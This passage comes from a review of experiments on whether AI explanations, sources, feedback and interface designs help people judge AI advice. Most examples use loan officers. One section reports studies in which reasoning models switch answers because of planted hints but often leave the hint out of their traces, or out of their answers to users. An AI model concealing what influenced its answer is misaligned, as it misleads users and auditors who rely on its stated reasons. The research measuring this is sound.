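where $c$ is the cost of checking, $1-a$ is the chance that the AI is wrong and $L$ is what a mistake would cost that person. Suppose the AI is right 90 per cent of the time and a mistake costs a loan officer half an hour of extra work. Checking is then worth up to three minutes of the officer's time. An explanation that takes ten minutes to check will go unread, even if the bank would lose £10,000 on a default, unless some of that loss reaches the officer.

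Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent that people managed alone in a pilot. Some people also saw the AI's route, which always went through a wall when the AI was wrong. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

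| What the researchers varied | People compared | Result |
|---|---:|---|
| Size of the maze, with or without a highlighted route | 340 | The route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, with no clear effect in small or medium ones |
| Route highlighted on the maze or written as directions | 340 | Highlighting led to less over-reliance in medium and large mazes |
| How obvious the AI's mistake was | 286 | Nobody accepted a wrong suggestion when the route turned blue after crossing a wall |
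| Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer | 114 | The larger bonus reduced over-reliance |
| Pay offered for mazes with and without a route | 76 | People gave up more pay for a route when the maze was harder or the route was easier to read |

*Some people's results appear in more than one of the first three rows.*

The comparison between highlighted and written routes is the most informative. Written directions such as "left, up, right, up" give the same route as a line on the maze, but readers have to trace it themselves. People who got written directions accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who got no explanation. Since both formats contained the same information, the difference in results probably came from the work needed to use it.

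The AI was wrong on about a quarter of the mazes in that experiment, so a person who accepted every suggestion lost an average of 12.5 cents per maze at the higher bonus rate and 0.25 cents at the lower one.

The evidence about maze size is less secure. The estimated benefit of the route was nearly twice as large in the largest mazes as in the medium ones, but the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, so the two effects could be the same. The result with the blue line comes from just 15 people. The biggest limitation is that the explanations always exposed a wrong suggestion through a visible mistake, whereas a language model can write a fluent case for a wrong answer with no obvious mistake in it.

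### Picture puzzles and law school questions

The large gain on law school questions comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, revised August 2026). The paper's other two experiments used picture puzzles, in which a person works out the rule behind a grid of shapes and chooses the missing panel.

In the first, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then after seeing either a written explanation or a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent with the AI's answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8 per cent, with the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 when they saw the explanation. The paper's first version claimed a general "persuasion paradox", in which explanations raise confidence without improving accuracy.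 The revision drops this claim and concludes that the best form of support depends on the task.

In the second experiment, 100 students each attempted ten difficult puzzles with one form of AI support or none. Students without AI got 24.6 per cent right, and those with AI got between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent right. Students shown written explanations, heat maps or probabilities did not do significantly better than those shown only the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong, students who saw its probability for each option found the right answer 37.5 per cent of the time, compared with 16.2 per cent for those who saw a written explanation. The difference in this ability, which Cohen and colleagues call error recovery, just missed statistical significance across all the forms of support (p = 0.055).

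On the law school questions, written explanations from a language model did best on every measure.

| What the students saw | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

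The gain in accuracy is large and statistically clear, but the evidence that explanations helped students recover from the AI's errors is weaker than Cohen and colleagues suggest. They report a highly significant difference in error recovery, but the test statistic is the same as the one for overall accuracy, which looks like a copying error. Each group of 20 students saw 80 wrong answers in total, so the reported percentages correspond to 22, 38, 29 and 28 recoveries. A standard test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.07. Comparing only the language model's explanations with the bare answer gives a p-value of about 0.009, or about 0.05 after allowing for the six possible comparisons between groups. These calculations treat every decision as independent, although each student made several. The evidence is much stronger for the two thirds of the 24-point accuracy gain that came from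 accepting right answers.

The contrast between the two tasks fits the idea that effort matters. A reader can compare a written argument directly with a written passage, but has to translate a description of shapes back into the picture. The prompt for the law school explanations also asked the model to write a sentence or two about each of the four options, so readers could compare them. But the puzzles and the law school questions also came with different AI models, so the experiments cannot show which difference was responsible for the contrast.

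### Sources, evidence and contradictions

A language model can make a factual answer easier to check by linking to its sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared providing links with explaining the answer. Its 308 participants each answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI answered half of the questions correctly. Each AI answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both. Participants did badly when the AI was wrong because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly.

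| What came with the AI's answer | Accuracy when AI was right | Accuracy when AI was wrong | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree with the AI more whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more when it was right and less when it was wrong. People were most accurate on average with sources alone, but only because the AI was wrong so often here. If the rates in the table stayed the same, adding an explanation to the sources would improve overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 57 per cent of the time.

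Of the 308 people who had links, 189 never clicked on one, although each had four chances. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked were right 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had links but didn't click. They also took about twice as long. People chose whether to click, so some of the difference may come from who they were. Links also raised people's confidence in their answers when the AI was wrong, from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, and some participants wrote that merely seeing sources made an answer more credible.

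Some of the explanations contradicted themselves, so readers could spot the AI's error without checking another source. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million, which is about half. People still agreed with wrong answers 69.7 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3 per cent when it was consistent. Only three of the twelve explanations of wrong answers contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not put them there deliberately, so something else about those three questions may have contributed to the difference.

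People read evidence much more often when it is on the screen. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. With one click, people could open either of two short documents that the AI had used. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, others an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and others only a restatement of the verdict and its certainty. Everyone then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research.

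About 64 per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and three people opened none. People reported using the evidence in 67.8 per cent of their decisions, more often than anything else on the screen. They used the AI's verdict 73.4 per cent of the time when it was right and 35.7 per cent when it was wrong, so they could tell right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well. The type of explanation did not significantly affect how well they did this.

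| What people saw with the verdict and evidence | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
|---|---:|---:|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of the AI's certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

Explanations reduced how often people opened all the documents, from 83 per cent of the time to between 55 and 57 per cent. Some people evidently used the explanation as a summary instead of reading everything.

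Everyone had the evidence, so with no comparison group the study cannot show whether the evidence was the reason people were good at spotting wrong verdicts. The eight claims may have been easier to judge than the questions used by Kim and colleagues. People who were unsure could also ask for more research, whereas Kim's participants had to commit to an answer. The researchers had also encouraged people to pay attention to the AI. In early trials they asked whether each claim was true, but some people read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a five-minute time limit.

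Evidence can also persuade people because of how it looks. Warren and colleagues removed the source names and told participants that all the documents were reasonably reliable, but participants still tried to guess the sources, and some took statistics as a sign of quality. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar from a trivia tournament in which 23 experienced players worked with AI teammates. Players tended to trust explanations that contained quotations or superficially resembled the question, although coherent reasoning and a correct understanding of the question were better signs that the AI was right. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question still helped teams abandon wrong answers 12 per cent more often.

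### Which reasoning traces help people find mistakes

A reasoning trace gives people steps to check, but its layout may affect how easily they find a mistake. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people traces in six formats. The problems covered arithmetic, logic and factual questions, and the researchers inserted one mistake into some of the traces. Participants had to say whether there was a mistake and, if so, which step contained it.

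| Format | People who preferred it overall | Mistakes located | False alarms on sound traces |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plan, followed by its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |
| Answer without a worked trace | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
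| Most common result of several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |

More people preferred the format with a plan than any other, but they located far more mistakes and raised fewer false alarms with plain step-by-step reasoning. A plan gives readers an overview, but it also gives them something else to compare with the steps, which may make a single wrong step harder to find.

Lim and colleagues present this as a conflict between what people prefer and what helps them, but the preference was narrow, at 13 people against 11. Participants also rated plain reasoning highest for how easy it was to understand and how far they would rely on it, so they did not misjudge it completely. Each format received at most 50 judgements, divided between sound and faulty traces, so one answer could change a percentage by two points or more. The 38-point gap in locating mistakes is probably too large to be due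 to chance, but the gap in false alarms could be.

These results come from short problems with one planted error. A loan officer reading a long trace would also have to notice when it leaves out something relevant, such as a second source of income, even if every step in it is correct.

### Checking an answer and judging the system

Suppose a language model reaches the answer to a mathematical problem by an internal shortcut and then writes a valid proof. The proof does not describe how the model found the answer, but a reader who checks every step can still be sure that the answer is right. Fok and Weld compare this to people who solve a problem by intuition and afterwards give a justification, which may be sound even if it misdescribes their thinking.

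A faithful explanation can also be useless for checking the answer. The complete list of weights in a large linear model shows exactly how the model calculated a loan applicant's score, but nobody could use it to work out whether the applicant will repay.

People who use a model's explanations to judge the model need those explanations to be faithful. A loan officer who reads ten sensible explanations about debt and missed payments may conclude that the model uses the right factors and will treat the next applicant sensibly too. That conclusion holds only if the recommendations were based on debt and missed payments rather than something unmentioned, such as the applicant's postcode. An auditor who reads reasoning traces to look for discrimination faces the same problem.

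Tests with planted hints can put a number on the faithfulness of reasoning traces. In *CRoS* (2026), the hint points to a wrong answer on a question that the model otherwise gets right, so a switch to that answer probably comes from the hint. Another language model decides whether the trace acknowledges it. The score is

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer where the trace acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}.$$

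*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the broadest recent measurements. Young gave 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the least faithful model acknowledged the hint in 39.7 per cent of its reasoning traces, and the most faithful in 89.9 per cent. A model's maker and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. Chen and colleagues (2025) reported rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

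How often traces acknowledged an influential hint also depended on the type of hint. Across all 12 models, they acknowledged 53.9 per cent of those that appealed to a user's opinion and a smaller share of those that appealed to consistency. Similarly, if a bank officer writes "I'm inclined to refuse" in a request to a model, that opinion may lead the model to recommend refusal but justify it entirely by the applicant's debts.

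It also matters whether the officer sees the model's thinking text or only its answer. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the models' thinking text but only about 28.6 per cent of their answers to users. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint and suppress it in the answer. A simpler possibility is that answers are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, an officer who reads only the answer is much less likely to learn about the hint.

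These percentages depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models or papers mean little. Newer models may also behave differently. But even the most faithful model in Young's study failed to mention about one in ten of the hints that changed its answer. So an officer who finds no mention of a postcode in a trace cannot conclude that the postcode did not affect the answer.

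## How feedback, training and interface design change the effect of explanations

A loan officer who cannot check a model's recommendation when it arrives may still learn from experience what the model's mistakes look like, but only if someone tells the officer the correct answer after each case (outcome feedback). A bank can also train its officers in advance, or change how and when the explanation appears.

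### How feedback can teach people to read explanations

Suppose the bank's model recommends approving 100 loans, and the officer approves them all. For 80 of the loans, the explanation mainly cites the applicant's steady income, and eight of these borrowers default. For the other 20, it mainly cites a recent pay rise, and 12 default. Both explanations sound sensible, so an officer who only reads them cannot tell which loans are riskier. If the officer also finds out who defaulted, they can learn to refuse the loans justified by a pay rise. On another 100 loans like these, they would then approve 72 good loans and refuse 12 bad ones, making 84 correct decisions, compared with 80 if they approved every loan.

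People can learn to recognise when a model is wrong if its explanations look different in those cases, even if the explanations are neither convincing nor faithful. For example, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights punctuation when its answer is wrong, which would make its errors very easy to learn to spot.

Real outcomes are usually harder to learn from. The officer would usually see the difference between default rates of 60 and 10 per cent after about ten loans of each kind, but would need about 200 of each if the rates were 20 and 10 per cent. That means following about 1,000 loans, because only one in five comes with the pay-rise explanation. Single outcomes also mislead, because a borrower with a 20 per cent risk of default will probably repay, which makes a risky approval look sound.

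Delayed feedback makes this worse. A borrower may default two years after the decision, when the officer has forgotten the explanation and the bank has replaced the model. The bank never learns some outcomes, because an applicant who is refused a loan cannot show that they would have repaid it. An officer who starts refusing every loan justified by a pay rise will therefore no longer find out whether that is still a good rule.

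### What happened in experiments with feedback

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that experiments understate how well people and AI can work together because participants get little chance to learn. They re-analysed the 74 studies behind Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback. Only ten studies gave outcome feedback to any group, and three of those examined how people's use of the AI changed from case to case.

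The table shows how people and AI together performed compared with the better of the two alone. The measure is Hedges' g, a standardised mean difference corrected for small samples.

| Experimental results | Number of results | Hedges' g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| **Explanations without feedback** | **148** | **−0.31** | **−0.48 to −0.11** |
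| **Explanations with feedback** | **24** | **0.30** | **−0.18 to 0.48** |

When people had explanations but no feedback, people and AI together clearly did worse than the better of the two alone. When people had both explanations and feedback, the combination tended to do better than either alone, although the interval includes zero. The estimated difference between these results is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. In studies without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

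We would expect this pattern if feedback taught people to read explanations, but it is only a correlation. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. The 24 results with both explanations and feedback come from ten studies at most, so one or two unusual studies could have produced the positive estimate. Researchers who gave feedback may also have chosen tasks to which people could more easily contribute. Berger and colleagues adjusted for each study characteristic that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, one at a time, and the direction of the effect stayed the same, but unrecorded differences between the studies could still explain the effect.

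The benefit of learning could also be larger than the estimate, because most studies report average performance over the whole session, including the early cases, before participants have learned much. In the three studies for which Berger and colleagues had case-by-case data, participants gradually moved towards a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals to learn from.

The re-analysis does not establish whether explanations help people who already get feedback. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, everyone got feedback, and explanations did not detectably improve accuracy.

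In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) randomised both explanations and feedback. In two experiments with 1,511 people in total, participants estimated how likely couples were to want a second date after speed dating. They first judged 12 couples without the AI's help, then saw its prediction for each couple and could revise their estimates. They saw either no explanation, a bar chart of the features that mattered most to the model overall, or a chart for the particular couple. Half of the six groups also learned after each revised estimate whether the couple had matched. The AI was right about 79 per cent of the time, and participants earned more money for more accurate estimates.

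Feedback increased weight of advice, a measure of how far people move towards the AI's estimate, by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. It reduced errors by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment, but the reduction of about 0.05 in the second was not significant. Explanations did not improve accuracy in either experiment and had no reliable effect on how much people relied on the AI. There was also no sign that explanations worked better with feedback.

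Feedback made people's reactions to the AI's estimates more extreme. They moved past the estimate in 21.3 per cent of cases with feedback, compared with 8.5 per cent without it, and moved away from it in 6.6 per cent, compared with 3.2 per cent. Ahn and colleagues think such overreactions explain why accuracy improved so little. Their data support this better for moves away from the estimate than for moves past it, because errors kept falling until people had moved about twice the distance to the AI's estimate. This is partly because their measure of error rewards extreme guesses. If a couple has a 70 per cent chance of matching, a guess of 100 per cent has an average error of 30 points, while a guess of 70 per cent has an average error of 42.

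People also overreacted to single bad outcomes, although one wrong prediction is weak evidence against an AI that is right 79 per cent of the time. When someone had moved towards the AI's estimate and that estimate turned out worse than their own, they relied on the AI less for the next couple and tended to do worse.

This experiment is the more direct test of whether feedback makes explanations useful, and the result is discouraging. But 12 cases give people little to learn from. In the lending example, only two or three of 12 loans would have the pay-rise explanation. The experiments show that a little feedback does not make bar charts useful, but people might still learn to use the charts over hundreds of cases.

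### Telling people about the model's limits in advance

A bank could try to spare its officers this slow learning by explaining the model's weaknesses during training. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) cites some support for this from an experiment by Chiang and Yin, in which a tutorial revealing an AI's limitations reduced over-reliance.

The effect was much weaker in a larger recent experiment. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked 418 people in the UK to rate an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each assessment came with a melanoma score, a score for how familiar the image was to the model, and a heat map. Beforehand, one group saw no example assessments, while three others saw either confident examples, unconfident examples or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that rotating,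 blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's assessment of the same lesion.

Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between people's trust ratings and six measures of the AI's actual performance, such as its accuracy on the cases they saw. The examples made no difference to trust. For trust in individual assessments, calibration differed significantly between the group that learned about the limitations and the group with no examples on only three of the six measures. On a general trust questionnaire, the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how trusting people were to begin with.

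Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases either. This is unsurprising, because participants received no feedback on which assessments were right.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw affected how well calibrated their trust was much more than the training they received beforehand. The set of cases accounted for about 31 per cent of the variation in calibration, and the training for about 3 per cent. Much of this gap may come from how calibration is calculated. If everyone rates the AI 70 out of 100, their ratings will be close to its accuracy on one set of cases and far from it on another, even if they have noticed nothing about its performance. In the ratings themselves, the set of cases accounted for only 6.4 per cent of the variation and the training for 5.4 per cent.

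### Why the same explanation helps one person and hurts another

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Each judged 65 images alone, then with a model's estimate, and then with an explanation as well. The explanation showed parts of earlier images that the model scored as similar. The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate, and to 14.3 with the explanation, though the second fall was not statistically significant.

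Results varied widely between clinicians, and some did worse with the explanation than without it. One agreed with the model 49 per cent of the time before seeing explanations and 98 per cent afterwards, while another went from 97 to 69 per cent. Two agreed with it every time in both stages. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by accepting its estimates.

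Errors tended to fall among clinicians who said the explanations had helped them (r = −0.74). But clinicians' age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. With ten participants, the study could have detected only a very strong predictor, and some of the differences between individuals must be due to chance. Still, a hospital could not use these results to decide in advance which staff should see explanations.

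Experience with AI may matter more. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice, saw an AI disagree with it and could then switch. Among those who saw a written explanation, people with no experience of AI switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73.3 per cent) as when it was right (76.7 per cent). Experienced people switched less often in both cases (36.9 per cent when it was wrong and 51.1 per cent when it was right). But bar charts misled experienced people most, with 59.0 per cent switching to a wrong answer.

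### Making people think before they accept advice

Explanations can fail because people read them instead of examining the case. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which people judged an AI's suggested changes to hospital shift plans. When the suggestions came with explanations, people looked more at the explanations and less at the plan. They accepted about as many suggestions as they did without explanations and were no more confident in their decisions.

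**Cognitive forcing** means designing an interface so that people have to think about a case before they can accept an answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor may have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested three such designs on 199 people. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a photograph of a meal and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time and gave reasons for its suggested replacements.

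Some people saw the advice with an explanation immediately. The others used one of three forcing designs, in which they had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button to see it. The table combines these three designs because their results did not differ significantly.

| | No AI | Explained advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
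| Right ingredient when AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| How complex the system seemed (out of 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but people given wrong advice were still far worse at spotting the ingredient than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy rose by only one point. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the 19-point gain on those meals alone would have raised overall accuracy by nearly five points. The smaller rise implies that forcing lowered accuracy by about five points on the meals where the AI was right. Forcing did not significantly reduce over-reliance on the complete decision, which included the replacement.

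Everyone who had the AI also had its explanations, so the experiment compares ways of presenting explained advice and cannot show what the explanations themselves contributed. In a real office, the delay would also do more harm than slightly worsening a rating, because an officer who handles 60 files a day would spend half an hour waiting if each recommendation took 30 seconds to appear.

Buçinca and colleagues worry that cognitive forcing mainly helps people with a high **need for cognition**, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking. Their own data give mixed evidence. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people who found the right ingredient from 8 to 29 per cent in the group with high need for cognition and from 9 to 26 per cent in the other group, nearly the same gain. A larger gap appeared only for the complete decision, which people in both groups rarely got right.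 In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 participants judge loan applications with various explanations. They found no difference in accuracy or mental effort between people with high and low need for cognition. They did not use cognitive forcing, so their result bears on explanations in general rather than on forcing.

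Asking people to decide first is the easiest of the three designs to add to a bank's software. But Cau and Spano cite several studies suggesting that its apparent gains may come from people agreeing with the AI more, including when it is wrong, instead of thinking harder.

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that forcing designs delay the recommendation but still explain only the option the machine recommends. If the machine recommends refusing a loan, an officer inclined to approve it gets the reasons for refusal but no help in testing the case for approval.

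Users of language models may need to question a model's plan, such as the steps it lists before drafting a report. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people writing tasks with an AI's plan and draft. Before they could review the draft, some had to answer questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and some had to do both. Questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most and did not add to mental effort. Doing both brought no clear extra benefit. However, people considered the questions about changed steps more helpful, so a company that chose between the designs by asking its staff would probably choose the less effective one.

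Researchers have mostly tested cognitive forcing in single sessions, as de Jong (2026) notes in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*. With repeated use, an officer may start giving automatic answers to a question that at first made them think.

### Leaving part of the explanation out

A **partial explanation** gives some of the reasons and leaves the person to work out the rest, in the hope that doing so will make them engage with the problem. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong et al., 2025) tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths, and 210 people who corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone saw a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one.

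Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions more than no explanation did, and full explanations reduced it further. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that leaving something out makes people think better. It fits more easily with Fok and Weld's account, because both tasks have answers that a person can check, and a full explanation gives them more to check. Partial explanations might still do better where a full one is persuasive but impossible to verify, such as a paragraph predicting that a borrower will default, but neither task tested this. People with a high need for cognition gained more from explanations here, unlike in Cau and Spano's study.

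### Letting people question the AI

Instead of reading a fixed explanation, a loan officer could ask follow-up questions, such as how the recommendation would change if the applicant borrowed less. To test whether such conversations lead to better decisions, He and colleagues had 306 participants judge ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time.

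One group saw only the advice. A second had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP and counterfactuals. A third got the same explanations from a chatbot with preset questions. A fourth had a version of this chatbot that also steered people back to the features they had relied on in their first decision. The last group could type any question to an assistant based on GPT-4, which chose a suitable explanation and put it into words.

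| | Accuracy | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Advice only | 62% | 0.35 | 0.57 | 22 |
| Dashboard | 65% | 0.50 | 0.29 | 34 |
| Chatbot with set questions | 67% | 0.60 | 0.23 | 52 |
| Chatbot with steering | 64% | 0.52 | 0.26 | 45 |
| Language-model assistant | 63% | 0.48 | 0.11 | 62 |

All four kinds of explanation made people give up right answers much more often. Most of this increase came with the dashboard, before any conversation, but the language-model assistant was significantly worse. When the AI was wrong, people who used the assistant kept their own right answer only 11 per cent of the time. Their accuracy was about the same as with advice alone, but the study took them nearly three times as long.

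The two reliance scores add up to 0.92 with advice alone and 0.59 with the language-model assistant, which suggests that people became worse at telling good advice from bad. But each person judged only ten loans and disagreed with the AI on few of them, so the individual scores behind these averages are rough.

He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something far better than they do. Consistent with this, people who used the language-model assistant were the worst at naming the features that most influenced the AI's output, although they rated their own understanding about as highly as the others did. A ready answer to every question may make a system seem competent even when the answers don't help anyone judge the loan. The steering was meant to encourage people to test their own reasoning, but it did not protect them.

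Conversations might work better when people can use them to check facts against a source. The assistant here could only explain how the model reached its prediction.

### Showing explanations only when they are likely to help

If explanations help in some cases and hurt in others, a bank could show them selectively. One way is to use the model's confidence. Let $c$ be the probability that a recommendation is right, $g$ the improvement in the officer's decisions from explaining right advice, and $h$ the harm from explaining wrong advice. If a correct decision is worth $V_r$ when the advice is right and $V_w$ when it is wrong, the bank should show the explanation when

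$$c\,g\,V_r > (1-c)\,h\,V_w.$$

Khanna and colleagues' experiment gives illustrative values of $g$ = 6.3 and $h$ = 4.9 percentage points. If a default costs £10,000 and a good loan earns £3,000, the bank should explain a recommendation to approve only when it is more than 72 per cent likely to be right. For a recommendation to refuse, the threshold is 19 per cent, because wrongly refusing a loan costs the bank only the £3,000 it would have earned. The bank should therefore use a separate threshold for each type of recommendation.

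This only works if the confidence figure is calibrated. Suppose the model reports 80 per cent confidence in a set of approvals. Explaining them gains the bank about £53 per decision if the model is right 80 per cent of the time, but loses about £83 if it is right only 60 per cent of the time. Gor and colleagues warn that neural networks are often badly calibrated, and that many of their highly confident predictions are wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that participants were more confident in their own decisions when the AI was more certain, and that explaining the reasons for its certainty did not affect their confidence.

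It is also unclear whether the bank should show explanations when the AI's confidence is above the threshold or below it. The formula is based on the assumption that explanations mainly persuade, in which case the bank should show them when the AI is probably right. But if an explanation lets people check the answer, it is most useful when the AI is probably wrong. The bank would have to know which of these its explanations do before choosing a rule. Explanations may add little at high confidence anyway, since Zhang and colleagues found that people already mostly agreed with the AI in those cases.

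The evidence for using confidence thresholds to decide when to explain an AI's answer is indirect. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* includes an after-the-fact calculation in which a threshold raised accuracy on picture puzzles from 60.5 to 69.5 per cent, but that threshold determined when to accept the AI's answer automatically.

Another option is to adapt to the user. Under the policy Khanna and colleagues simulated, only less competent doctors would get explanations of the advice. A hospital would have to know who those doctors are and tell some staff that they will get less information than their colleagues. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) tested adapting to users' current trust in the AI instead. With advice from a simulated AI, laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. Each person handled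 30 cases, learned the correct answer after each one and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

The doctors accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40 per cent otherwise. The researchers therefore showed reasons supporting the AI's answer when trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. In the best case, this reduced inappropriate reliance by 38 per cent and improved accuracy by 20 per cent. Forcing people to pause when their trust was high also reduced over-reliance, but pauses did not help people who trusted the AI too little.

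These are some of the most encouraging results for any interface design, but each group had only 20 doctors or 30 laypeople, and the headline figures are the best of several. The method also depends on asking people how much they trust the AI after every case. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from behaviour but could not do so accurately enough. An officer who realised that a low trust rating led to more arguments for the AI might also change their ratings.

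Selective explanation may conflict with duties to give reasons. He and colleagues read the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as giving people a right to meaningful explanations of AI predictions. If a bank produced explanations only for its confident recommendations, it would have none for the applicants whose cases were most doubtful, who may have the best grounds for a challenge.

The bank could avoid part of this problem by producing an explanation for every case, storing it for applicants and auditors, and showing it to officers only when it is likely to help. But the stored explanation explains the model's score, and the officer makes the final decision. If an officer refuses a loan without seeing the explanation, the officer's reasons may have nothing to do with it, so the bank would need to record them separately.

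## What field studies in organisations found

A field study follows people in their own organisation, or at least has them decide on its real cases. Loan officers in a bank, for example, know their work, can talk to colleagues about the software and eventually learn which loans were not repaid. Few participants in the experiments described so far had any of these advantages. A field study can measure results that matter to the organisation, such as sales. In a field experiment, the researchers also control who gets which kind of advice.

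Field studies have their own weaknesses, because companies rarely let researchers deliberately give staff wrong advice and nobody can observe what would have happened if an employee had decided differently. The three studies below come from a fashion company, a competition for social entrepreneurs and the clothing retailer Zara. Only the competition study compared the same recommendations with and without an explanation.

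### A fashion company's visible and hidden models

DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) ran a field experiment at a large multinational fashion company, reported in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*. Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade. Its allocators decide how many of each product to send to each store, aiming to avoid both shortages and unsold stock.

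Allocators got recommendations from an interpretable model for half of the decisions and from a machine-learning model that they could not follow for the other half. The interpretable model took a weighted average of sales in the previous three weeks. The machine-learning model searched 16 weeks of data for patterns and accounted for promotions and holidays.

Anyone can work through a weighted average. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for last week, 0.3 for the week before and 0.2 for the week before that, and a store sold 10, 6 and 4 handbags in those weeks. The model predicts

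$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 6 + 0.2 \times 4 = 7.6,$$

so it recommends sending eight. An allocator can see that last week's ten sales pushed the figure up, decide that they were a fluke and send five. With the machine-learning model, the allocator sees only the eight.

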